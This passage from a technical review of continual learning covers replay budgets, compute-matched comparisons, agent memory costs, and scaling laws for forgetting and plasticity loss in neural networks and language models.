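Riemer, Klinger and colleagues (2017), in *Scalable Recollections for Continual Lifelong Learning*, set a weaker requirement, that the store grow more slowly than experience. If it grew as the square root of experience, for example, a hundred times the experience would need ten times the storage. Their method compresses each experience into a short code, from which a second network rebuilds an approximate copy for replay. Compression alone does not meet the requirement, because storing a fixed-length code for every experience still makes storage grow linearly, though at a lower rate. The number of codes must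 also grow more slowly than experience, and in their tests they capped it.

### Growing replay and growing networks

If a developer fixes the total amount of replay per update, the compute needed for replay stays bounded, but each earlier task gets less replay as tasks accumulate. Replaying a fixed amount from each earlier task avoids this, but the compute needed then rises with every update.

*Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026) compared the two using a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that learned logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following in turn. In each stage, the model learned the new field from an expert model by *distillation*, which means training one model to match another's output probabilities. For replayed questions from earlier fields, the teacher was the model's own previous version.

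| Replay plan | Replay steps over five stages | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 42.87 |
| 7 steps per stage, shared among earlier fields | 28 | 46.66 |
| 3 steps per earlier field from the third stage on | 34 | 48.12 |
| 7 steps per earlier field | 70 | 48.95 |

The second and third plans use almost the same amount of replay, so most of the 1.5-point difference probably comes from how they distribute it. The best plan's replay also grows fastest, since K fields need 7K(K − 1)/2 replay steps. For 20 fields that is 1,330 steps, about three times the number spent on new material.

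Qiu also tested a method without replay, which saves a copy of the model after every stage and uses all the copies as teachers in a final recovery stage. This method was 1.17 points behind the shared replay budget after three fields but 1.97 points ahead after five, so a developer who had stopped the experiment after three fields would have picked the wrong method for five. The recovery stage needs fewer steps than the largest replay plan, but the number of stored models grows with the number of fields, and each model takes up about 3 gigabytes with 16-bit weights.

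Merging the weights of the five experts directly scored 52.29, better than all of these, and used far less compute because it needed no training. This method requires keeping every expert until the end, and the test conditions favoured it because all five experts descended from the same model. Merging the experts one at a time as they arrived scored 50.42, but the resulting model responded safely to only 19.6% of one set of harmful prompts.

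Other methods protect old skills by adding parameters. Progressive networks create a new network for each task and connect it to all the earlier ones. Lesort notes that the parameter count grows quadratically with the number of tasks; fifty tasks give 1,225 pairs of networks to connect. Freezing the parameters that matter for old tasks keeps the model the same size, but leaves fewer free parameters for each new task.

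Riemer and colleagues point out that the extra parameters added per task usually take up much more storage than a replay store for the same task, so a fair comparison must count both. *LibContinual* (2025) adds the network's memory to whatever else each method stores and compares methods under the same total, because accuracies can mislead when memory is counted differently.

### Comparisons at equal compute

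Researchers long treated memory as the scarce resource and paid less attention to compute. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 papers on continual learning from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited the number of stored examples, and more than half never mentioned how much compute their methods needed.

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) argued that these priorities were the wrong way round for many applications. Storing CLEAR, a large image collection used in this research, cost at most 6 cents a month, while one training run on it cost about 100 dollars. If a batch of that size arrived every month for fifty months and all were kept, the total would be 1,275 batch-months of storage at 6 cents each, or at most 76.50 dollars. Total storage cost grows quadratically with the number of batches, as the cost of full retraining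 does, but it starts so low that it hardly matters.

The group therefore let every method keep all past data and fixed the compute per update instead. In one test, a network already trained on 1.2 million images was given 60,000 new ones at each of 20 steps. Each update could process 600,000 images, which was a quarter of the stored data by the last step. The baseline drew images at random from everything seen so far. In more than 1,500 GPU-hours of experiments, no established method beat it, including methods that chose examples more cleverly, used distillation or corrected the network's last layer. The gap between the baseline and the other methods widened as the compute budget shrank.

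In *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*, Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) tested methods on a stream of 39 million dated photographs, where the task was to identify where each was taken. While a slow method trained, new photographs kept arriving and an outdated model had to make the predictions. A method that needed k times the baseline's compute could learn from only one batch in k. GSS, a way of choosing which examples to store, needed about six times the baseline's compute and so missed five batches out of six. Simple replay of recent examples beat the methods that needed more compute.

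Ghunaim and colleagues tested whether more chips would let the slower methods keep up. They slowed the stream and gave the baseline the same extra compute, which it used for more replay, and the baseline still performed best. These two studies overturned many earlier rankings, but both used image classifiers, and neither compared continual training with periodic retraining of a language model.

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) compared continual training with periodic retraining, using 114 monthly collections of web pages from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on about 2.9 billion tokens a month, for a total of 440 billion. They also trained seven models from scratch, roughly one every two years, on 1.16 trillion tokens in all. With half of each month's tokens replayed from earlier data and a learning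 rate that declined over the years, the continual model almost matched the retrained series on older months and was 0.021 nats better on current months, using 38% of the series' compute.

The saving comes from replacing seven training runs. The last retrained model saw 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continual one, and scored slightly higher on a set of 22 general tasks (50.6, against 50.1 for the best continual run). A developer who needs a single model in July 2024 is therefore better off training it once. But a developer who needs a current model every month would need about 18.8 trillion tokens to retrain monthly by the same rule, 43 times as many as the continual run.

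TiC-LM also shows a drawback of uniform sampling. When Li and colleagues gave all months seen so far an equal share of a fixed token budget, the newest month's share shrank to 1/114 by the end, or about 26 million tokens. Loss on current months was 0.034 nats higher than when half the budget was reserved for new data, while loss on older months was almost the same. The best ratio of old to new data also depended on the subject. Replaying old data helped with mathematics and the established programming library NumPy, where old pages remain useful, but hurt with PyTorch, a newer library that changes quickly.

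### Memory outside the model

An *agent* is a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser. It can learn from experience without changing its parameters if a program saves notes and retrieves the relevant ones later. The simplest version puts the whole history into every prompt, and so into the key-value cache. If the model answers one question after each of 50 equally long sessions, it reads 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 sessions' worth of text, the same sum as for full retraining.

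*Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured ten memory systems. With histories of about 360,000 tokens, a question took about 38 seconds when the model read the whole history, and less than 0.1 seconds with Mem0, which stores short facts extracted from the conversation. But extracting those facts from one history used 1.05 million joules, whereas building a keyword index with BM25, which needs no language model, used 32 joules.

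The group then lengthened one user's history from 64,000 to about a million tokens. Storage grew roughly in proportion, reaching 7 to 62 megabytes depending on the system, and none of the systems deleted anything by default. Retrieval time hardly changed. In systems where the language model itself selects what to write, the number of tokens it processed to build the memory grew faster than the history, because the model compares each new item with a growing store. In one of these systems, Letta, that number rose steeply beyond 256,000 tokens of history, which a test on a short history would not show.

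Whether an expensive memory is worthwhile depends on how often the agent uses it. Over N queries, the average cost is

$$\bar C_N = \frac{C_{\text{build}} + C_{\text{maint}}(N)}{N} + \bar C_{\text{query}},$$

where the terms stand for building the memory, maintaining it and answering one query. Averaged over a set of benchmarks, Mem0 took 4,108 seconds to build its memory and 2.2 seconds per query. BM25 took less than a second to build its index and 7.4 seconds per query. Without maintenance, Mem0 saves time after 4,108/5.2, or about 790 queries. But it answered only 26.8% of questions correctly, compared with 55.8% for BM25, so the two are not really interchangeable. (Many of the tests reward exact matches, which suits a keyword index.)

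New sessions can also arrive before an agent has finished recording earlier ones. If sessions arrive every 5 seconds and the system needs 10 seconds to record each one, it is 25 sessions behind by the time the 50th arrives. Omri and colleagues measured recording times from about a millisecond to about 10 seconds, with some above 100 seconds.

A larger memory store can also make an agent perform worse. In *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026), grouping similar memories and keeping fewer of them worked better than keeping them all, until compression removed essential information. As the store grew, the retrieved memories matched the task more closely, but performance peaked at an intermediate size. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) cites evidence that errors in an unrestricted store spread into later work. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026)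 found very little further gain beyond a moderate size, while retrieval kept using more resources.

### A proposed scaling law for agent memory

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, from October 2026, proposes a formula for how much a stored memory can improve an agent whose parameters stay fixed:

$$\varepsilon^{*} - \varepsilon_{\infty} \approx \max_j\ a_j\,x_j^{-\alpha_j}$$

Here ε* is the lowest error that any memory system of a given kind can reach, and ε∞ is the error that no amount of memory removes. The four resources x_j are experience, storage capacity, the text read per query, and the compute for writing and maintaining the memory, each measured relative to a reference amount. The constants a_j and exponents α_j have to come from experiments. This formula takes the largest of its terms, whereas Hoffmann's loss formula adds them, so here the scarcest resource sets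 the error.

Suppose the storage term is 0.20, the reading term is 0.08, the other terms are smaller, and the storage exponent is 0.5. Quadrupling storage cuts the error above the floor from 0.20 to 0.10. Quadrupling it again cuts the storage term to 0.05, but the error above the floor falls only to 0.08 because the reading term is now the largest. A forecaster who varied only storage could mistake this plateau for the limit of what memory can do.

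The paper derives the storage exponent for one simple case. If the i-th most useful fact is needed with a frequency proportional to i^(−s), and the agent stores the most useful facts first, the share of questions it cannot answer falls as storage^(−(s − 1)). With s = 1.5, halving that share takes four times the storage. With s = 1.2, where more questions depend on rare facts, halving it takes 32 times the storage.

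A second relation gives the storage needed to maintain a given performance as experience E grows:

$$B_{\text{req}} \propto E^{\nu}$$

When a system learns unrelated facts, ν = 1. The value is smaller when its experiences share rules or skills, which gives the slower growth that Riemer and colleagues asked for.

The law is still a hypothesis, because the paper's curves use constants chosen for illustration and its measurements are small-scale. In a test on ten long conversations, quadrupling the text read per query raised the score by 0.89 points when the agent kept an eighth of the history and by 3.82 points when it kept all of it. This supports the idea that reading and storage limit each other, but it does not establish a power law.

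On a fixed set of questions about research ideas, Mem0 improved an agent's score by 7.1 points after 64 training conversations, then lowered it by 10.4 after 128 and by 13.9 after 256. The memory was less than half full, so a lack of storage did not cause the decline. The formula also fits this result badly, because every term in it falls or stays the same as resources grow, so it cannot produce such a decline. The formula could be defended as a description of the best possible memory system, with Mem0 falling short of that, but this defence makes it hard to refute because nobody can measure the best possible system.

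The paper has a separate version for agents that write new knowledge into their parameters, where new entries can overwrite old ones. It defines a load ratio,

$$\rho = \frac{I(E)}{\kappa M},$$

where I(E) is the information to retain in bits, M the number of memory parameters and κ about 2 bits per parameter. Above some critical load, the error should rise. If load is what matters, the error due to overwriting should follow the same curve in small and large memories when plotted against ρ. This prediction is untested, because existing studies vary either the size of the memory or the amount written to it, but not both.

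A developer can check a lifetime projection without any such law by running one long stream and recording the resources used and the score at every update. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) found that memory designs changed rank as histories grew, and it recommends testing at the history lengths expected in use. Short tests are especially misleading about resource use. In the plan that replays a tenth of every earlier batch, the first ten updates use 1.45 units each on average, which suggests a total of 725 for 500 updates, but the true total is 12,975.

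## Whether larger models can keep learning for longer

A lifetime cost projection is useful only if, after hundreds of updates, the model still learns and remembers well. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new, while *loss of plasticity* makes new skills harder to learn. A network can have one problem without the other. For example, a network that masters every new task but fails the previous one is forgetting but still plastic.

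### How researchers measure the two problems

To measure forgetting, researchers train a network on T tasks in turn and test it on all of them along the way. If a(t,i) is the accuracy on task i after training on task t, the average forgetting is

$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{t<T} a_{t,i} - a_{T,i}\right),$$

the average drop from each task's best accuracy to its final one. This measure favours networks that never learned much. In an example from Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, one network falls from 100% to 80% and another from 40% to 30%. The second has the smaller drop, but it has lost a quarter of its accuracy and the first only a fifth. Graldi's group therefore divides each drop by the best accuracy.

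Measuring plasticity requires new tasks. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) used a long series of equally difficult tasks and recorded how well the network learned each one. If the tasks differ in difficulty, researchers can use a *probe* instead. At intervals they copy the model, train the copy for a fixed number of steps on unfamiliar material that is the same each time, record how quickly it learns, and discard the copy.

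Extrapolating from early tasks can predict improvement when performance will later decline. In one of Dohare's experiments, each task was to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. The network got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did little better than a linear classifier, and with some settings it did worse. Well-tuned networks typically improved over the first tasks before they declined.

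This can happen when earlier training both helps and harms later learning. Suppose the loss on task t is

$$L(t) = 3 + 0.5\,t^{-0.5} + 0.002\,t,$$

with constants invented for illustration. The middle term stands for what earlier tasks contribute to later ones, and the last term for slowly accumulating damage. The loss falls from 3.50 on the first task to 3.18 on the ninth and 3.15 on the 25th, then rises to 3.25 on the 100th and 3.48 on the 225th. A power law with a floor, fitted to the first nine tasks, can only predict further improvement. The damage term is just 0.018 by the ninth task, and a slightly higher floor would hide it.

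### Conflicting results on forgetting

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) found in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* that larger models forget less if they have been pretrained. They pretrained networks on about 14 million labelled images, then trained them on five categories from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and then on the other five. A network with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first five categories, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Networks trained from scratch showed no clear benefit from size. The larger pretrained networks were also more accurate to begin with, so the researchers stopped their training on the first five categories early to match the accuracy of the networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less.

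Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021) found in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* that wider networks forgot less, even without pretraining. Adding layers did not help and sometimes made forgetting worse.

| Network and tasks | Width | Accuracy just after learning a task | Average forgetting | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, 5 sets of rotated digits | 32 units | 95.5% | 36.9 points | 65.9% |
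| Two layers, 5 sets of rotated digits | 2,048 units | 96.6% | 26.7 points | 75.2% |
| Ten layers, 20 sets of photographs | standard | 81.1% | 37.3 points | 47.1% |
| Ten layers, 20 sets of photographs | 8 times standard | 87.5% | 29.4 points | 59.7% |

Mirzadeh's networks made five passes over each task's data. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, trained similar ten-layer networks for longer, until they had fully learned each task, and the benefit of width disappeared. An earlier study, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), used 30 passes per task and also found that forgetting hardly depended on width.

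In Mirzadeh's figures, the wider networks learned each task better. Forgetting divided by the accuracy just after learning also fell from 46% to 34% on the photographs as the networks got wider. These results do not fit Wenger and colleagues' argument that width had seemed to help because briefly trained wide networks learned less and so had less to forget. Something else about longer training must have removed the benefit.

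### Width helps when the features stay put

Graldi and colleagues offer an explanation based on a network's *features*, the intermediate signals it computes from its input. If training on a new task changes the features, the parts of the network that used them for old tasks stop working properly. A very wide network can sometimes learn a new task through tiny changes to many parameters, which leave its features almost intact. Researchers call this *lazy* training, as opposed to *rich* training, which changes the features substantially.

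Which of the two happens depends partly on the *parameterisation*, the rule for adjusting a network's starting values, output and learning rate as it gets wider. Graldi's group compared two. Under the neural tangent parameterisation, which is equivalent to the default in PyTorch, features change less as width increases. Under the maximal update parameterisation, or μP, they change by the same amount at every width. For a network of width w, μP uses

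$$\text{output} \propto \frac{1}{\gamma_0\sqrt{w}}, \qquad \text{learning rate} \propto \gamma_0^2\,w,$$

where γ₀ controls how much the features change. Values near 0 give lazy training, and 1 gives fully rich training.

In the main test, the group divided CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two categories each. Wider networks forgot less under the neural tangent parameterisation but not under μP with γ₀ = 1. The group found the same difference with a small network on Permuted-MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of handwritten digits differently. Equations for an infinitely wide network gave consistent results, but solving them took so much computation that the group used only 30 images.

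The group then varied γ₀. On CIFAR-10, forgetting stayed low up to about 0.1 and rose steeply above that. Greater width reduced forgetting only below this point. Some feature change helps the network learn each task, and final accuracy was best at a γ₀ of about 0.1 on both datasets, whatever the width. A developer can therefore tune γ₀ on a narrow network and keep the value for a wide one. But when the network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 categories at once, the best value was 1. Tuning on a fixed, shuffled dataset would therefore select a setting that causes severe forgetting when the tasks arrive in sequence.

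The best value also depends on how similar the tasks are. It moved towards 1 when the group left more of the digits' pixels in place and, on Split-TinyImagenet, which has 200 categories of photographs, when each task had 40 categories instead of 2. With 40 categories per task, the features from the first task also worked for the later ones and hardly changed afterwards, and greater width again reduced forgetting.

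This would reconcile the earlier studies. Mirzadeh trained wide networks only briefly, so they stayed lazy. Wenger trained for longer, which changed the features even in wide networks. Ramasesh's pretrained networks already had features that suited the new tasks. Graldi and colleagues confirmed that longer training changes features more and increases forgetting. Adding layers also changes features more under the usual parameterisations, which may be why depth did not help Mirzadeh's networks.

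The evidence comes from small image classifiers without replay, and the group suspects that its rule for setting the learning rate contributed to the steep rise in forgetting. Still, developers often choose μP for scaling studies because the best learning rate for a small model also works for a large one. If they measured forgetting under the default parameterisation but built the large model with μP, they could wrongly expect the extra width to reduce forgetting.

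### A scaling law for forgetting in language models

For language models that have finished pretraining, larger size does seem to help. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, studied *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They used five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, 12 kinds of text and up to 30 million tokens of each. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the original pretraining text:

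$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D_{\text{ft}}^{\,\beta}}{\left((1+Bp)\,N\right)^{\alpha}} + E$$

D_ft is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N the number of parameters, and p the share of pretraining text mixed into the fine-tuning data. The constants differ for each kind of text and are unrelated to those in Hoffmann's formula. For scientific papers, α is 0.74, β is 0.30, A is 1,523, B is 544 and E is 0.06. With 30 million fine-tuning tokens, the formula gives these increases in loss:

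| Parameters | No pretraining text | 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.68 nats | 0.22 nats |
| 1.27 billion | 0.11 nats | 0.07 nats |

Mixing in 1% of old text reduces forgetting as much as making the model 6.4 times larger (1 + 544 × 0.01 = 6.44). If the model and the fine-tuning data both grow tenfold, the part of the forgetting above E falls by almost two thirds. A larger model reduces forgetting less for some kinds of text than for others, with α ranging from 0.32 for web pages to 0.81 for books.

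This law leaves out the length of pretraining. Bethune and colleagues trained every model on about 100 tokens per parameter, and some developers now use twenty times that.

### When longer pretraining backfires

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each copy. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on general tests. This put it at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

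To find out why, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise raised the loss more in models that had trained for longer. With more pretraining, the loss after adding noise first fell, because the models improved faster than they became fragile, and then rose as the fragility grew faster. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, and with larger learning rates the loss began to rise after less pretraining.

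The group saw no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. These models might still decline with more training, since they were trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter and the 1-billion-parameter model began to decline at about 2,500. Ramasesh and colleagues had found that forgetting only decreased with longer pretraining, but they may have stopped before the point where it starts to rise.

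Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the fragility to learning-rate decay. *Sharpness* measures how strongly the loss function curves upwards as the parameters move in the most sensitive direction. In simple gradient descent it tends to rise to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate allows ten times the sharpness. Language models are trained with more complicated optimisers, and there is only partial evidence that these follow the rule. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that decay improves a model's pretraining results but makes it harder to adapt. Decay also lowers the final loss and makes scaling laws more accurate, so a forecaster who compares recipes by loss alone will favour models that are harder to update.

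### An onset law for loss of plasticity

In Dohare's experiments, larger networks lost plasticity more slowly. The networks were image classifiers with a few layers and 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer. Over 150 tasks, the smallest networks declined the most, but even the largest declined somewhat.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in transformers trained on ordinary text. They trained eight models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the embedding tables. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then on the same amount of each of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, before returning to English. One cycle took 40 billion tokens, and the experiment ran for up to 48 cycles.

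The probe was 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which never appeared in the main training. The group scored the copy by the area under its loss curve during the probe, so a lower score meant faster learning. They restarted the optimiser and the learning-rate warm-up for every language and otherwise kept the learning rate constant, so learning-rate decay cannot explain the decline they found.

Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model improved until the seventh. The changes were small. At its best, the largest model's area was just over 1.5% lower than after its first cycle.

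The group also probed within cycles to locate each turning point. Vietnamese was easier to learn after English than after Japanese, which obscured the trend. They therefore used only probes after Chinese, German and Russian, which had similar effects. They averaged three neighbouring probes and took the lowest point as the onset. The table also gives the value from their fitted law and the number of training tokens per parameter at the measured onset.

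| Parameters | Measured onset (task) | Onset from the law | Tokens per parameter at measured onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 | 6,100 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 | 2,500 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 | 2,900 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 | 2,300 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 | 5,000 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 | 3,200 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 | 2,900 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 | 1,900 |

The law is

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

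where T is the number of the task at onset and P the number of parameters outside the embedding tables. Doubling the model delays the onset by a factor of 1.77.

The group concludes that size alone cannot prevent plasticity loss, since the onset comes later in larger models but increases less than proportionally with size. But the exponent has a standard error of 0.10, so with eight models its 95% interval runs from about 0.58 to 1.08, which includes the value of 1 that would mean proportional growth. Averaging three probes may also have made any onset before task 6 undetectable. If the smallest models began to decline before then, the true exponent would be higher.

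The group also trained the three smallest models on all eight languages mixed together. These models lost plasticity too, so abrupt changes of language are not the only cause. After 475 billion tokens of mixed text, the 27-million-parameter model began to learn more slowly than it had at the first probe. When the languages came one at a time, this happened after 320 billion tokens.

None of the group's measurements inside the networks reliably predicted the decline in plasticity. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive. But inactive units did not keep accumulating in the 12-million-parameter model, although its plasticity declined more. The size of the parameters and the behaviour of attention also did not consistently track the decline.

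### Whether larger models get there sooner

Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training data grow in proportion to model size. If the onset grows more slowly, larger models reach it sooner relative to the length of their training. Each task has 5 billion tokens, so the law puts the onset at

$$\frac{5\times10^{9}\,T}{P} \approx 65{,}000\,P^{-0.173}$$

tokens per parameter. The following figures are calculations from this formula, not measurements.

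| Parameters | Predicted onset | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of a 20-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion tokens | 1,800 | 90 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 | 64 |
| 70 billion | 60 trillion | 860 | 43 |

The margin starts out very large and shrinks by about a third for every tenfold increase in model size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need about 2 × 10²⁰ parameters to reach the onset during training. The 70-billion-parameter example, with 15 trillion tokens, would finish training at a quarter of the token count predicted for the onset. Small models with very long training are closer to the limit. The law predicts the onset at about 10 trillion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the smallest Llama 3 model, which is that size, was trained on 15 trillion.

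For a continual learner, the absolute number of tokens matters more than the ratio, and larger models can learn from more tokens before onset. The 3-billion-parameter model that learned from 114 months of web pages had trained on 440 billion tokens by the end. The law predicts onset at 4.5 trillion tokens, which the model would take more than a century to reach at 2.9 billion tokens a month. Its success is therefore little evidence of how long a model can keep learning from a much faster stream.

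None of these numbers is reliable far beyond 314 million parameters. A model with 70 billion is more than 200 times larger, and the interval formula for a fitted line gives a 95% range of roughly 8 trillion to 480 trillion tokens around the predicted 60 trillion. The prediction also depends on the type of curve, since a straight line fits the eight onsets almost as well as the power law but predicts 126 trillion, while a logarithmic curve fits somewhat worse and predicts 1.2 trillion. The power law did best when the group predicted each model's onset from the other models, but that mostly tests predictions within the range of sizes they had tried.

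The onset also depends on the probe and the training recipe. It marks the point where accumulated damage outweighs what other languages contribute to learning Vietnamese, and results on a probe closer to the training data could start to decline at a different time. A model does not stop being useful at the onset, because the early decline is tiny.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues note that their predictions agree with Springer's results, in which the 1-billion-parameter model declined after about 2.5 trillion tokens and the 7-billion-parameter model had not declined by 3 trillion. This is weak support because Springer's models trained on a fixed mixture of data, so their decline may be a different problem. Rofin and colleagues describe such models as more plastic, meaning they change too easily and so forget more. Springer's results fit both descriptions. After instruction tuning, the models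 did worse at both the new skill and the old ones, but after training on images and text, only some of the old skills suffered.

### Remedies and what they cost

Mixing 1% of pretraining text into the new training data helps protect a model against forgetting. Bethune and colleagues found that this did not make the model worse at the new material, though training took somewhat longer to reach its best point. It requires the original data, which people who download a finished model often lack. Lowering the learning rate can also reduce forgetting, and it needs no old data. In tests on four models with a billion parameters each, Rofin and colleagues found that lower rates preserved more general ability at the same fine-tuning loss. Lower rates usually need more training steps, and Springer and colleagues warn that restricting changes to the model can also limit what it learns.

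Replay does not necessarily preserve plasticity. In another of Dohare's experiments, an 18-layer network learned 100 categories of photographs, five at a time, while still training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues removed this gap with *continual backpropagation*, which resets the least useful units to random starting values during training. It scores each unit by its activity and the strength of its outgoing connections. A reset unit's outgoing connections start at zero, so the reset adds no noise to the network's output. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates, so the resets take very little compute. It kept a simulated walking robot improving for 50 million steps, whereas the standard method had collapsed by 20 million.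 Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues list it as a candidate for language models but have not tested it on their own models.

Penalising large parameters, as weight decay does, is simpler. It kept Dohare's photograph classifier improving for at least 5,000 tasks, but it made the robot's parameters so small that the robot could not settle on a good way of walking. The language models in the 2026 study lost plasticity despite a weight decay of 0.1, a common setting. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work in which stronger weight decay made language models more adaptable but raised their pretraining loss.

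Retraining from scratch restores plasticity but takes much more compute, as calculated in the previous section. A developer could in principle use the onset law to decide when to retrain. A 1-billion-parameter model that takes in 100 billion tokens a month is predicted to reach onset after 18 months, but the 95% range is roughly 5 to 60 months. Regular probes are a better guide. In the 2026 study, one probe per cycle added 5 billion tokens to every 40 billion of training, or 12.5% more compute.
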